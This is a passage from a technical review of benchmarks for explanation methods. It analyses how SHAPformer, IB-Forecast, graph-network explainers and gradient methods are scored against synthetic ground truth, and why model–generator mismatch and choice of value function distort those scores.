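Part of the conflict may come from the design of the length datasets. In these datasets, a series belongs to class 0 because its pattern stops after 30 steps, so the quiet steps that follow are also evidence, but the mask excludes them. Calculating the degradation score also involved removing 30 steps from class 0 and 60 from class 1, which makes the classes hard to compare. Neither problem affects the amplitude datasets, where both windows have 60 steps, yet the sine waves still produced opposite results.

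Level shifts were the main exception, with a smaller gap between the classes and fairly low scores for both. For the long shift, several explanations scored worse than random against the mask. Baer and colleagues think the attributions concentrated on the points where the level changes and mostly ignored the flat stretch between them. That is a sensible way to detect a shift, but it lowers the score because the mask also includes the flat stretch.

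Ismail and colleagues had seen a similar conflict in 2020, when they replaced the highest-ranked cells with new background values. In most cases, the explanation methods whose top cells caused the steepest drop in accuracy when replaced had the lowest precision and recall. They drew the replacements from the same process as the original background, so unrealistic inputs probably don't fully explain the disagreement.

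## Tests of explanation methods on synthetic forecasts

Hertel and colleagues built their load generator to test SHAPformer, the Transformer they trained to forecast from incomplete inputs. Its explanations came much closer to the ground truth than those of four other methods. The reason is hard to identify because SHAPformer differs from the other methods in several ways.

### How SHAPformer leaves inputs out

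A Transformer combines its inputs through a mechanism called attention. It calculates a score *a* for each input vector, converts the scores to weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. The weight of input *i* is

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(a_i)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j)}$$

If three inputs have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. To leave out the first input, SHAPformer sets its score to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the first input gets no weight and the other two get 73% and 27%. The rest of the network then receives nothing from the first input, and nobody has to choose a replacement value for it.

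On the synthetic data, SHAPformer has 14 feature groups, seven for past days of load and seven for covariates. In every training sample, it leaves out each group with a probability of 50%. Hertel and colleagues note that without this training, the network could behave arbitrarily when an input is absent. To explain a forecast, they run the trained network on all 2¹⁴ = 16,384 coalitions of groups, so the calculation needs neither random orders nor background data.

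SHAPformer is trained to minimise the squared error, so it learns a value function that approximates the observational value of each coalition, which the ground truth is also based on. The match isn't exact, because leaving out a past day's load also removes that day's covariates, but Hertel and colleagues assume the effect is negligible.

Training took 10.6 hours, compared with 0.9 hours for the ordinary Transformer. An explanation takes 22 seconds, and each additional feature group doubles the number of coalitions. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Nikoltchovska and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to ready-made models that already accept incomplete inputs, but evaluates the explanations against domain knowledge instead of a ground truth.

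### Results on the synthetic load data

KernelSHAP, PermutationSHAP and WindowSHAP all explain the same ordinary Transformer.

| Method | Network explained | Global error (percentage points) | Local error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer | SHAPformer | 1.64 | 0.016 |
| WindowSHAP | Transformer | 5.41 | 0.049 |
| PermutationSHAP | Transformer | 7.98 | 0.056 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | Itself | 8.04 | – |
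| KernelSHAP | Transformer | 11.09 | 0.063 |

The networks forecast almost equally well, with a root mean squared error of 0.060 for SHAPformer and 0.059 for the other two. The Temporal Fusion Transformer has no local error value because its weights don't show the direction of an effect. It also produces separate weights for past and future inputs, and Hertel and colleagues found that neither set, nor any linear combination of the two, resembles the ground truth.

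Hertel and colleagues don't report the local error of an uninformative explanation, but the recipe gives a rough lower limit. The true attributions for each hour add up to the difference between that hour's expected load and the overall average, and this difference has an average size of about 0.25. With eight features, an explanation of all zeros would therefore have a local error of at least 0.03. SHAPformer's error is about half of that. The other three errors are above 0.03, so those methods may not have done better than all zeros.

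SHAPformer and PermutationSHAP attributed almost no importance to the two random covariates, while KernelSHAP, WindowSHAP and the Temporal Fusion Transformer attributed some. For WindowSHAP, the cause may be sampling error. If it draws new background values for each coalition, the average forecast changes slightly whenever a feature joins, even if that feature has no effect on the network's output. A low attribution to the random covariates is only weak evidence that a method's other attributions are accurate, since PermutationSHAP's global error was almost five times that of SHAPformer.

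SHAPformer also reproduced the main interactions. Its attributions for the hour follow the daily curve, and a higher multiplier makes them larger. Weekends and holidays pull the forecast towards zero, as they should. The multiplier's attributions form an X when plotted against its value, with one line for positive loads and the other for negative ones.

### The underestimated month

The exception was the month, for which SHAPformer's attributions follow the correct sine wave but with too small an amplitude, both in the global plots and in the two local examples in Hertel and colleagues' preprint. They think the noise is probably the cause.

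Noise alone is unlikely to be the reason. It is independent from hour to hour, while the month shifts all 168 hours of a week in the same direction. Averaged over a week, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with a typical month effect of up to 0.05.

The base load is a bigger obstacle because it is also constant within a sample, so it doesn't average out there. After the multiplication, it typically ranges from −0.25 to 0.25, five times the month's amplitude. The month accounts for only about 6% of the variance in a sample's overall level. Its effect is still detectable with 100,000 training samples, because each month appears in more than 8,000 of them and the differences in base load nearly cancel when averaged across those samples.

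A more likely reason is that the month is largely redundant, so learning its effect does little to improve SHAPformer's predictions during training. Even one day of past load should give a fairly good estimate of the level, so the month is useful mainly when all seven days are absent. If the software leaves out each day independently, all seven are absent in only 1 of 128 training samples, or about 780 samples in each pass through the data. In those samples, knowing the month reduces the expected squared error by about 1% if nothing else is known. Training therefore includes few examples of the coalitions that produce the month's attribution in the ground truth.

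Nobody has published a test of this explanation, but one would be simple to run. With all past load absent, the average forecasts for March and September should differ by 0.1. A smaller difference would mean that SHAPformer hasn't learned the effect, so its low attribution for the month correctly describes its own forecasts. Retraining it with all past load absent in half the samples should then improve the attribution.

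### Three possible causes of SHAPformer's lead

SHAPformer may have scored best because its attributions contain less estimation error, because its training led it to use the inputs differently, or because its value function is closer to the benchmark's. Hertel and colleagues don't separate these causes, so readers can only infer their relative importance from the set-up.

Estimation error certainly contributes. KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP explain the same network and fill in absent inputs in the same way, so they should agree given enough computation, but their global errors differ by three points. PermutationSHAP treats all 2,520 hourly values as separate features, and Hertel and colleagues used only two random feature orders for its published explanations because more would have taken too long. Its reported runtime of 1,124 seconds was measured with ten orders, so its speed and accuracy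 figures come from different settings.

The second possible cause is the network itself. The ordinary Transformer always received every input during training, so it could learn to rely on one of two redundant inputs and ignore the other. SHAPformer had to learn to use both, because either could be absent. The networks also differ in size. In the preprint, Hertel and colleagues list a width of 512 for SHAPformer on the synthetic data and 64 for the ordinary Transformer. The two networks may therefore use the inputs differently even though their forecast errors are nearly equal.

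The choice of value function could produce a large gap even with a perfect model and no estimation error. In the earlier example with an hour, a lag and a multiplier, the correct interventional attributions would have a global error of 30 percentage points if scored against the observational ones. KernelSHAP, PermutationSHAP and WindowSHAP all draw absent inputs without regard to most of the known inputs, so the benchmark penalises them for using a different value function.

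WindowSHAP's second place isn't enough to identify the cause either, because the method differs from PermutationSHAP in three ways that could each have reduced its error. It has far fewer features, uses more orders relative to their number, and draws more realistic replacements, such as 24 consecutive hours of real load.

Three controls would separate the causes:

- Estimation: treat the past load as one feature, as the ground truth does, and evaluate all 256 coalitions of the eight features. With 100 background samples, this takes 25,600 model calls, slightly fewer than the 28,000 that WindowSHAP uses now.
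- Training: apply the same procedure to SHAPformer with every input filled in, and compare the result with the ordinary Transformer's. Giving both networks the same width would remove the difference in size.
- Value function: keep the ordinary Transformer, but use the generator to draw absent inputs that fit the known ones. If its error fell close to 1.64 points, the definition would explain most of SHAPformer's lead.

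Repeated training on the synthetic data would also help. Hertel and colleagues average over five training runs only for the real datasets, where SHAPformer's importance percentages had a standard deviation of 1.6 to 1.8 points between runs. This variation is about as large as SHAPformer's global error on the synthetic data, although the 3.8-point gap between SHAPformer and WindowSHAP is probably too wide to be chance.

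Hertel and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. In constructing their ground truth, they assume that Shapley values are the right definition, that dependencies between inputs should count, and that the trained model faithfully represents the generator. They write that if a model breaks these assumptions, a faithful explanation of it will differ from the ground truth. They also acknowledge that they used only one synthetic dataset.

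They also make the stronger claim that SHAPformer is true to both the data and the model. This holds if "true to the model" means that the attributions correctly describe how the forecast changes when inputs are absent. But the forecast a user receives comes from the network with all inputs present. Suppose SHAPformer uses only the hour when both the hour and the lag are available, and uses the lag when the hour is absent. The lag then gets credit for a forecast that would stay the same if the lag's value changed. Whether that credit is correct depends on whether the user wants to know the effect of removing inputs or of changing their values.

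### A benchmark with planted drivers

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, score forecast explanations against a mask instead of signed amounts. Their forecaster, IB-Forecast, first removes each channel's level, scale and learned daily cycle from the past data. It cuts the remainder into short patches, and a second network opens or closes a gate for each patch. IB-Forecast predicts the future remainder from the open patches alone, then adds back the cycle and level. The open patches are the explanation. A penalty with weight β, the information bottleneck, limits the information passing through the gates.

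Each synthetic sample has four channels with 96 past hours and 24 future hours. In each channel, the past *x* and the future *y* are

$$x_t=\mu+s\,(p_t+b_t+z\,r_t+\varepsilon_t),\qquad y_t=\mu+s\,(p_t+z\,g_t+\varepsilon'_t)$$

Here μ is the level, *s* the scale and *p* a 24-hour cycle whose phase is the same in all four channels. The background *b* is a mixture of waves that appears only in the past. The driver *r* is a planted event, and *g* is its effect on the future. The indicator *z* is 1 in half the channels on average and 0 in the rest, and the two ε terms are noise.

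The benchmark has three versions. In the first, the driver is a six-hour pulse. In the second, called decoy, the generator also adds a weaker and noisier copy of the pulse elsewhere in the channel. In the third, the driver is a 24-hour ramp. The mask marks only the driver:

| Component | Relation to the future | In the mask? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Changes it | Yes | It is the event to find |
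| Level and scale | Set its height and spread | No | IB-Forecast reports them separately |
| Daily cycle | Continues into it | No | IB-Forecast reports it as a learned profile |
| Background | None | No | It is irrelevant by construction |
| Decoy copy | Predicts it but doesn't cause it | No | The clean pulse is a better source |

Every added shape averages to zero over the past window, so the window's average gives the level but no information about the driver. A model therefore cannot learn about the driver through a component that the mask excludes.

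The mask leaves out the level, even though the level ranges from −3 to 3 and so strongly affects the forecast. Every past hour contains information about the level. A Shapley explanation of the complete forecast would give credit for that information, but scoring against the mask treats any such credit outside the driver as an error. The mask is therefore correct only if the explanation is meant to show which departures from the usual pattern mattered. *Hierarchical Industrial Demand Forecasting with Temporal and Uncertainty Explanations* (2026) instead adds anomalies to real series and scores how the explanation changes, which should cancel much of the credit for the original data.

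Zheng and colleagues explained 256 test windows per version and averaged the scores over three training runs. The first three columns below are areas under the ROC curve, and the last is precision averaged over all thresholds. PatchDecomp forecasts by adding up a separate contribution from each patch.

| Method | Pulse | Decoy | Ramp | Precision, pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.471 |
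| PatchDecomp | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 | 0.755 |
| Occlusion | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 | 0.711 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.549 | 0.493 | 0.515 | 0.193 |
| Random | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.031 |

Occlusion and integrated gradients are applied to IB-Forecast, so comparing them with its own mask keeps the trained model fixed, unlike the comparison with SHAPformer. The mask scores only 0.02 to 0.05 higher than occlusion in area under the ROC curve. The Temporal Fusion Transformer's built-in weights perform close to random here, and they also did poorly on the load data.

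IB-Forecast has the largest ROC areas but much lower precision than PatchDecomp. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower precision to extra patches that IB-Forecast opens around each event. Each patch is six hours long, so a six-hour pulse usually overlaps two, and the model has to open 12 hours to read the whole pulse. The ramp is difficult for every method because the future depends only on its total rise. A model can estimate the rise from a few hours near both ends, but the mask includes all 24.

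PatchDecomp's ROC area falls from 0.900 to 0.815 when the decoy is present, and Zheng and colleagues say this is because the model uses the decoy. If so, its explanation correctly credits the decoy, and the lower score reflects the model's behaviour. Using the decoy isn't necessarily a mistake, because the past data contain noise even at the clean pulse, and a second reading of the same event can slightly improve a forecast. PatchDecomp's mean squared error on the pulse data is 0.16, compared with 0.30 for IB-Forecast, but its access to the whole window probably explains more of this difference than the choice of patches around one event.

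The decoy result for IB-Forecast also depends on β. With β at 0.1, the setting in the benchmark, the ROC area is 0.85 to 0.88. With β at 0.02, it falls to between 0.09 and 0.36, below chance, because the model selects the decoy instead of the pulse. Zheng and colleagues use 0.02 for seven of their eight real datasets. The same β can affect different datasets differently, so the models for those datasets may not have this problem, but the good decoy score at 0.1 isn't evidence that they don't.

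## When the trained model has not learned the generator

If the ground truth comes from the generator, a bad score isn't necessarily the explanation method's fault. The argument has three premises:

1. The ground truth describes the generator.
2. The explanation describes the trained model.
3. Equally accurate models can use different inputs.

An explanation can therefore differ from the ground truth because the model differs from the generator, even if the method explained the model perfectly. In symbols, if φ with a hat is the explanation and both sets of true attributions follow the same definition,

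$$\hat\phi-\phi_{\text{generator}}=(\hat\phi-\phi_{\text{model}})+(\phi_{\text{model}}-\phi_{\text{generator}})$$

The first bracket is the method's error, and the second is the model's departure from the generator. A benchmark score combines the two, so a wrong explanation can get a good score if they cancel.

### Two perfect models with different attributions

In the small generator, *y* = *s*(0.5 + 0.5*m*), a model can find *s* either from the hour or, if last week's multiplier was 0, by doubling the lag. At an hour when *s* is 0.8 and *m* is 0.4, a model that uses the hour and a model that uses the lag both forecast 0.56, and they agree at every other hour too. Their interventional attributions are:

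| Model | Hour | Lag | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the hour | 0.48 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Uses the lag | 0 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

The generator uses the hour, so the first row is also the interventional ground truth. Against that ground truth, a perfect explanation of the model that uses the lag has a mean absolute error of 0.32. An explanation that assigned zero to every feature would have a lower error, 0.19. A method that attributed 0.48 to the hour would get a perfect score, even though this model ignores the hour.

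The observational rule avoids this problem because it gives the hour and the lag equal credit in both models. The problem is therefore less serious for the test of SHAPformer, whose value function is close to the observational one. But the two models have the same observational values only because both are perfect. If a model has failed to learn part of the generator, as SHAPformer may have failed to learn the effect of the month, its correct observational values can differ from the generator's.

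### Evidence from graph networks

Researchers who study graph neural networks have examined this problem most closely. These networks classify structures made of nodes and edges, such as molecules. The researchers' benchmarks usually attach a small shape, called a motif, to a random graph. The motif determines the correct label and serves as the ground-truth mask.

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) describes several ways in which testing explanations against ground truth can go wrong. In one, as Chaszczewicz (2023) explains in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a network has to distinguish graphs with motif A from graphs with motif B. It can output "A" by default and "B" only if it detects motif B. It then never uses motif A, so an explanation that highlights A would be wrong. A network may also need only part of a motif.

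Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found an example of this in a popular benchmark that attaches 80 five-node "houses" to a graph of 300 nodes. The network has to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside one. For the middle nodes, the triangular roof or the square base alone was nearly always enough for a correct prediction. They propose testing several candidate motifs on the trained network and using the best one as the ground truth. This brings the ground truth closer to what the model uses, but a part that is sufficient on its own isn't necessarily the part the network uses when the whole house is present.

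*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) accepts several ground truths and scores an explanation against whichever one it matches best. In a dataset of molecules, for example, a carbon ring with either of two chemical groups counts as a valid reason to predict that a molecule causes mutations. This rule avoids penalizing correct explanations of unusual models, but it also lets some wrong explanations pass. If both rows of the table above counted as valid, a method could credit the hour in a model that uses the lag and still get a perfect score. The tester also has to think of every valid answer in advance.

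Making sure that a model has learned the generator is difficult even for simple data. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained three types of graph network on four synthetic datasets, and all of them reached 100% accuracy on training and test data. In one dataset, each graph contains either a house or a ring of five nodes. A house has one more edge than a ring, so the average number of edges per node is 2.08 in one class and 2 in the other. A network can classify every graph by this average without recognising a house. Two other datasets have a similar shortcut.

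Fontanesi and colleagues scored explanations by ROC area, first against the planted motif and then against the nodes with the most edges, which raise the average. The results for one of the three networks, a graph echo state network, were:

| Dataset | Method | Planted motif | Nodes with many edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| House or ring | Integrated gradients | 0.776 | 1.0 |
| House or ring | CAM | 0.769 | 1.0 |
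| Grid or no grid | Integrated gradients | 0.808 | 1.0 |
| Grid or no grid | CAM | 0.806 | 1.0 |
| Grid and house, or only one | Integrated gradients | 0.777 | 0.987 |
| Grid and house, or only one | CAM | 0.696 | 1.0 |

CAM (class activation mapping) calculates how much each node adds to a class's score. For another of the networks, a graph isomorphism network, integrated gradients scored 1.0 against the planted motif on the house-or-ring data and only 0.412 against the nodes with many edges. In a benchmark with just one of these networks, the same method would have looked either mediocre or perfect.

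This evidence is partly circular, because Fontanesi and colleagues used the explanations to find out which rule each network had learned. For the graph isomorphism network on the grid data, the two methods point to different rules, since integrated gradients match the nodes with many edges better, while CAM matches the grid better. A more direct check would be to add edges to a graph without a grid until its average passes the threshold. A network that counts edges should then change its prediction.

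### Checking that the model is accurate

The most common remedy is to test explanations only on accurate models. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded cartoon backgrounds that contained no information about the shape. Because their networks were about 99% accurate, they assume that the networks use the pixels marked as ground truth. The accuracy shows that the networks use the shapes, but not that they use all of each shape, since a corner may be enough to rule out a circle.

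*AGOP-IxG* scores explanations only for correctly classified test samples, which made up 84% to 92% of the total. It excludes the rest because a network may have used different features to reach a wrong answer. But a network can also use irrelevant features when it answers correctly. The generator adds noise before choosing each label, so some training labels contradict the underlying rule. The network fitted every training sample, so it must have memorised these exceptions, and irrelevant features can help with that because they distinguish one sample from another.

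The benchmark's results suggest that its trained network had not learned the generator. On the linear dataset, input times gradient gave 30% of the credit to the 15 irrelevant features, even though the scores include only correct predictions. A nonzero attribution from this method requires a nonzero gradient, so the network's output does respond to those features. The paper's proposed method first filters the gradient to keep only the directions that matter most across the training data, which reduces the irrelevant features' share to 7%. The benchmark counts this purely as an improvement because the attributions are closer to the generator, although they describe the network's gradient less accurately.

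An accuracy check is weakest when inputs are redundant. Both models of the small generator predict perfectly, so no accuracy threshold can separate them. Noise makes the lag less reliable than the hour, but this improves the check only a little. Suppose the multiplier is 0 in both weeks and each load value contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The root mean squared error is then 0.05 for the model that uses the hour and 0.071 for the model that uses the lag, because the lag also contains last week's noise. A model that takes 80% of its estimate of *s* from the hour and 20% from the lag has an error of 0.051. In the earlier example, its attributions would be about 0.38 for the hour and 0.10 for the lag, but few researchers would reject a model whose error is 2% above the minimum. On the full load dataset, the Transformers' errors were almost 20% above the minimum.

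### Building the model by hand

Another remedy is to avoid training. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network computes a known formula exactly. They compare this with unit tests in software engineering, which check one function of a program at a time. One network adds up weighted inputs. In another, a yes-or-no input changes the weight of a second input, as when salary matters more for the credit score of one age group than another. In a third, one input cancels another, as when a normal temperature reading should no longer reassure a doctor because the patient has just taken a drug against fever.

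Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Weighted sum, hand-built | Interaction, hand-built | Cancellation, hand-built | Cancellation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
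| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.253 |

All of the methods explain the weighted sum correctly, but cancellation is hard for gradient methods. For example, a network might output *x* − 10*c* when this is positive and 0 otherwise. If *x* is 2 and *c* is 1, the output is 0 and small changes to either input leave it at 0, so both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives both inputs zero, because the output is 0 along the whole path. Yet removing *c* would raise the output to 2. Shapley sampling, which like PermutationSHAP averages over random orders of the inputs, includes the case without *c*, so it detects that *c* cancels *x*.

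Gradient methods did better on the trained networks, and Lee and colleagues suspect this is because those networks spread the cancellation over many neurons. That can't be the whole explanation, because a gradient depends only on the function a network computes, not on how its neurons implement it. The trained networks must have computed a somewhat different function. Their predictions had a mean squared error of 0.160, and the training data don't determine the output for values of *c* between 0 and 1, which integrated gradients use.

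Knowing the model exactly makes it easier to find faults in attribution software. In one test, some inputs raise the scores of all classes equally and so do not affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference input, should assign these inputs zero attribution. Its implementation in Captum, a widely used library, had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place, and correcting it reduced the error to 0. On trained networks, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so a benchmark without hand-built models would probably not have revealed the fault.

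Even for a hand-built model, the true attributions depend on which definition is used. Lee and colleagues calculate them by setting inputs to a reference value, usually 0. Shapley sampling's error of 0.073 in the interaction test may therefore reflect a different way of dividing an interaction's effect among the inputs rather than a mistake.

The main drawback of hand-built networks is their lack of realism, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on them may not carry over to real networks. One of their experiments shows how much results can depend on the model. They trained two versions of a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt, and one version did so more reliably. Removing one word at a time assigned all of the credit to the trigger word in the more reliable version, but only 8% in the other. Integrated gradients performed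 worst of five methods on both.

Forecasting makes it harder to build a model by hand. Anyone can program the small generator's formula as a model, but the full load generator's formula contains a base load and a daily curve that the model never receives. A hand-built forecaster would have to estimate them from last week's load, and there are many reasonable ways to do that. Its builder would know exactly which inputs it uses, but would also have chosen how much it relies on the past load and how much on the calendar, and a trained network might rely on them in different proportions.

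### Measuring the truth on the trained model

A tester can derive the ground truth from the model instead of making the model match the generator. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth did this in *FunnyBirds* (2023), the dataset from which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues made their silhouettes. The dataset contains computer-generated birds of 50 classes, each with its own combination of parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. Because the images are synthetic, a researcher can remove a wing and show exactly what was behind it. The resulting change in the network's output is the wing's true importance. According to Domeniconi and colleagues, the FunnyBirds score averages whether an explanation includes the necessary parts, whether its attributions correlate with the measured changes, and whether it highlights different parts for different classes.

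This approach gives each of the small generator's two models its own ground truth. If the tester replaces *s*, the lag and *m* with their averages of 0, one at a time, the changes for the model that uses the hour are 0.56 for the hour, 0 for the lag and 0.16 for *m*. For the other model, they are 0 for the hour, 0.56 for the lag and 0.16 for *m*. The ground truth still depends on the definition used, which, like input times gradient, counts the interaction twice.

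An intervention can also produce inputs that never appeared in the model's training data, such as a noon forecast with a lagged value typical of 6 a.m. FunnyBirds avoids this by including birds with missing parts in the training data, much as SHAPformer's training leaves out inputs. But this training can encourage a network to use several redundant parts, since any one of them could be missing. The test is fair to that network, but its results may not apply to one trained only on complete inputs.

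Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to time series by following the outline of each silhouette and recording the distance from its centre at every point, which gives a series of up to 1,251 steps. To measure a wing's importance, they removed it from the image, converted the new outline to a series and recorded the change in the classifier's output. The averages were:

| Method | SIM | ROC area |
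|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 |
| T-SHAP, fixed windows | 0.424 | 0.490 |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | 0.386 | 0.490 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.007 | 0.500 |

The classifier was not very accurate, with an F1 score of 0.63. This score combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the low accuracy doesn't matter because the changes in output are well defined for any model. They are right about the comparison itself, and people often most need explanations of a model's mistakes. But the ranking of methods comes from a single weak classifier, and the earlier tests on planted boxes showed that scores can depend more on the network than on the method.

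RISE may lead partly because its attributions are smooth, like the ground truth. It hides long, smooth stretches of the series, and the ground truth gives every step within a part of the bird the same importance. RISE's ROC area of 0.709 suggests that it also identified some of the right parts. The ground truth may also be faulty. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the centre fixed so that the series before and after a removal line up, but removing a wing usually changes the length of the outline, which would shift all the later points to different steps. The classifier may then respond to the shift as well as to the missing wing.

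KernelSHAP's score of 0.007 is probably too low to result from poor estimates alone. If the true importance were spread evenly over 1,251 steps, an explanation that attributed all importance to nine of them would have a SIM of 0.007 and a ROC area very close to 0.5. KernelSHAP may therefore have given nonzero attributions to only a few steps. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also suggest that the score was low because KernelSHAP treated every step as a separate feature and because they used a small background dataset to save time. Grouping the steps into windows, as T-SHAP does, would test the Shapley approach more fairly.

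### When the truth and the method are the same calculation

For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used three inputs between 0 and 1, each divided into 100 steps. The label depends on whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

$$0.5\sin\frac{\pi x_1}{2}+0.25\sin\frac{\pi x_2}{2}+0.125\sin\frac{\pi x_3}{2}$$

They trained a network to predict the label, and its F1 score was 0.98. An input's true importance is the change in the network's output when that input falls by one step:

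$$g_j=f(x)-f(x-0.01\,e_j)\approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

Here *e* with subscript *j* means that only input *j* changes. The right-hand side is the gradient multiplied by 0.01, and the 0.01 cancels when SIM scales the importances to add up to 1. The gradient method had a SIM of 0.980. The other five methods scored between 0.560 (LIME) and 0.784 (LORE). LORE fits decision rules to inputs near the one being explained.

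The gradient method's win was therefore close to guaranteed by the definition. An example with the sum itself, before the threshold, shows how much the definition matters. Suppose the inputs are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The shares of importance are:

| Input | One step down | Gradient | Contribution relative to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ = 0.2 | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| *x*₂ = 0.8 | 13% | 13% | 47% |
| *x*₃ = 0.8 | 7% | 7% | 23% |

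The last column shows each input's contribution to the sum, which is also its Shapley value or integrated gradient with a baseline of 0. The curve is steep at 0.2 and nearly flat at 0.8, so a small change in *x*₁ affects the output most, even though *x*₂ contributes more to the sum. If the ground truth is the effect of one step, the gradient has a SIM of almost 1, while the correct contributions relative to 0 have a SIM of only 0.50. If the ground truth were the change when an input is set to 0, the contributions would get a perfect score and the gradient would get 0.50. Most of the methods that scored low in the experiment used a baseline of 0, so their scores are poor evidence that they explained the network badly.

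The win shows that the software computes gradients correctly and that the network's output is fairly smooth over a distance of 0.01. It also suggests that gradients suit someone who wants to know the effect of a small change, but it doesn't show that they are better at dividing up a prediction. The nonlinear test in *AGOP-IxG* has a milder version of the same problem, because the ground truth and the proposed method are both forms of input times gradient. It is milder because the ground truth uses the generator's gradient instead of the network's, so even a perfectly calculated network gradient could score badly.

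An informative test needs a ground truth that shares the method's definition of an attribution and is calculated more accurately than the method can calculate it. For example, exact Shapley values can be used to test KernelSHAP's estimates if both use the same value function, because any differences are then estimation errors.

The load generator could support such a test. A tester could follow Hertel and colleagues' ground-truth procedure but calculate each coalition's value from a trained network's forecasts instead of the generator's formula. Comparing the resulting attributions with the generator's would show how far the network departs from the generator, and comparing them with an explanation method's output would show that method's error.

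## Features that improve a prediction without being related to the target

Even when a tester knows exactly what a model computes, researchers can disagree about whether an input deserves any credit. The disagreement is sharpest for suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the target but help a model cancel noise in another input. Haufe and colleagues give a minimal example with two inputs:

$$X_1=Y-X_2$$

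The target *Y* and the input X₂ are independent, so X₂ alone is useless for predicting *Y*. The other input is X₁ = *Y* − X₂. Adding X₂ to X₁ recovers *Y* exactly, so the best prediction is X₁ + X₂, which gives X₂ a weight of one.

### A meter that needs correcting

In an invented forecasting example, a grid operator's meter reads 50 MW too low for every degree its cabinet is warmer than usual. A faulty fan causes the temperature changes, so they are unrelated to the weather or the load. Today the meter shows 50 MW above average and the cabinet is one degree warmer than usual, so the actual load is 100 MW above average. Tomorrow's load will equal today's, so a model that has learned to correct the meter using the cabinet temperature forecasts 100 MW above average.

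In units of 50 MW, X₁ and X₂ are both 1 and the forecast is 2. Let *Y* and X₂ have normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, which makes this a very bad meter. The coalition values are:

| Known inputs | Interventional value | Observational value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ | 1 | 0.5 |
| X₂ | 1 | 0 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 2 | 2 |

The interventional rule keeps the absent input at its average of 0. Each input therefore adds 1 to the prediction whether it is included first or second, so both attributions are 1.

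Under the observational rule, a reading of X₁ = 1 could mean that *Y* is high or that X₂ is low. Both vary equally, so the expected value of X₂ is −0.5 and the expected output is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If only X₂ = 1 is known, the expected value of X₁ is −1, which cancels X₂ and gives 0. The attributions are therefore

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.5-0)+\tfrac12(2-0)=1.25,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(2-0.5)=0.75$$

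The interventional rule assigns 50 MW to the cabinet temperature, and the observational rule assigns it 37.5 MW. Cabinet temperature and demand are unrelated, but an engineer could read either figure as a sign that a warm cabinet goes with high demand. Cooling the cabinet by a degree wouldn't change the forecast, because the meter reading would rise by 50 MW and the correction would fall by 50 MW.

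Haufe and colleagues think suppressors are common in real data. They describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model needs the patient's age to detect unusual readings.

### The statistical association property

Haufe, Wilming and their co-authors argue that an explanation shouldn't credit such inputs. A method has what they call the statistical association property if it gives a feature credit only when that feature is statistically associated with the target:

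$$e_j\neq 0\;\Rightarrow\;X_j\not\perp Y$$

Here *e* is the attribution of feature *j*, and the struck-out symbol means "not independent of". The rule works in one direction only, so a method may assign zero attribution to a feature that is associated with the target.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how common methods behave in a similar two-class problem. X₁ contains the class plus noise, and X₂ contains only noise, which is correlated with the noise in X₁. If the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, the best linear classifier gives X₂ a slightly larger weight than X₁, with the opposite sign.

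The following table gives results for the methods that Haufe and colleagues list as violating the property, using the simpler example X₁ = *Y* − X₂ with both inputs equal to 1.

| Method | What it measures | Result for X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per unit of X₂ | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient times distance from a baseline of 0 | 1 |
| LIME | Slope of a linear fit near the input | Nonzero, like the weight |
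| Layer-wise relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition | Share of the output traced back through a network's layers | Nonzero, like the weight |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output at each value of X₂, ignoring its correlation with X₁ | A line with slope 1 |
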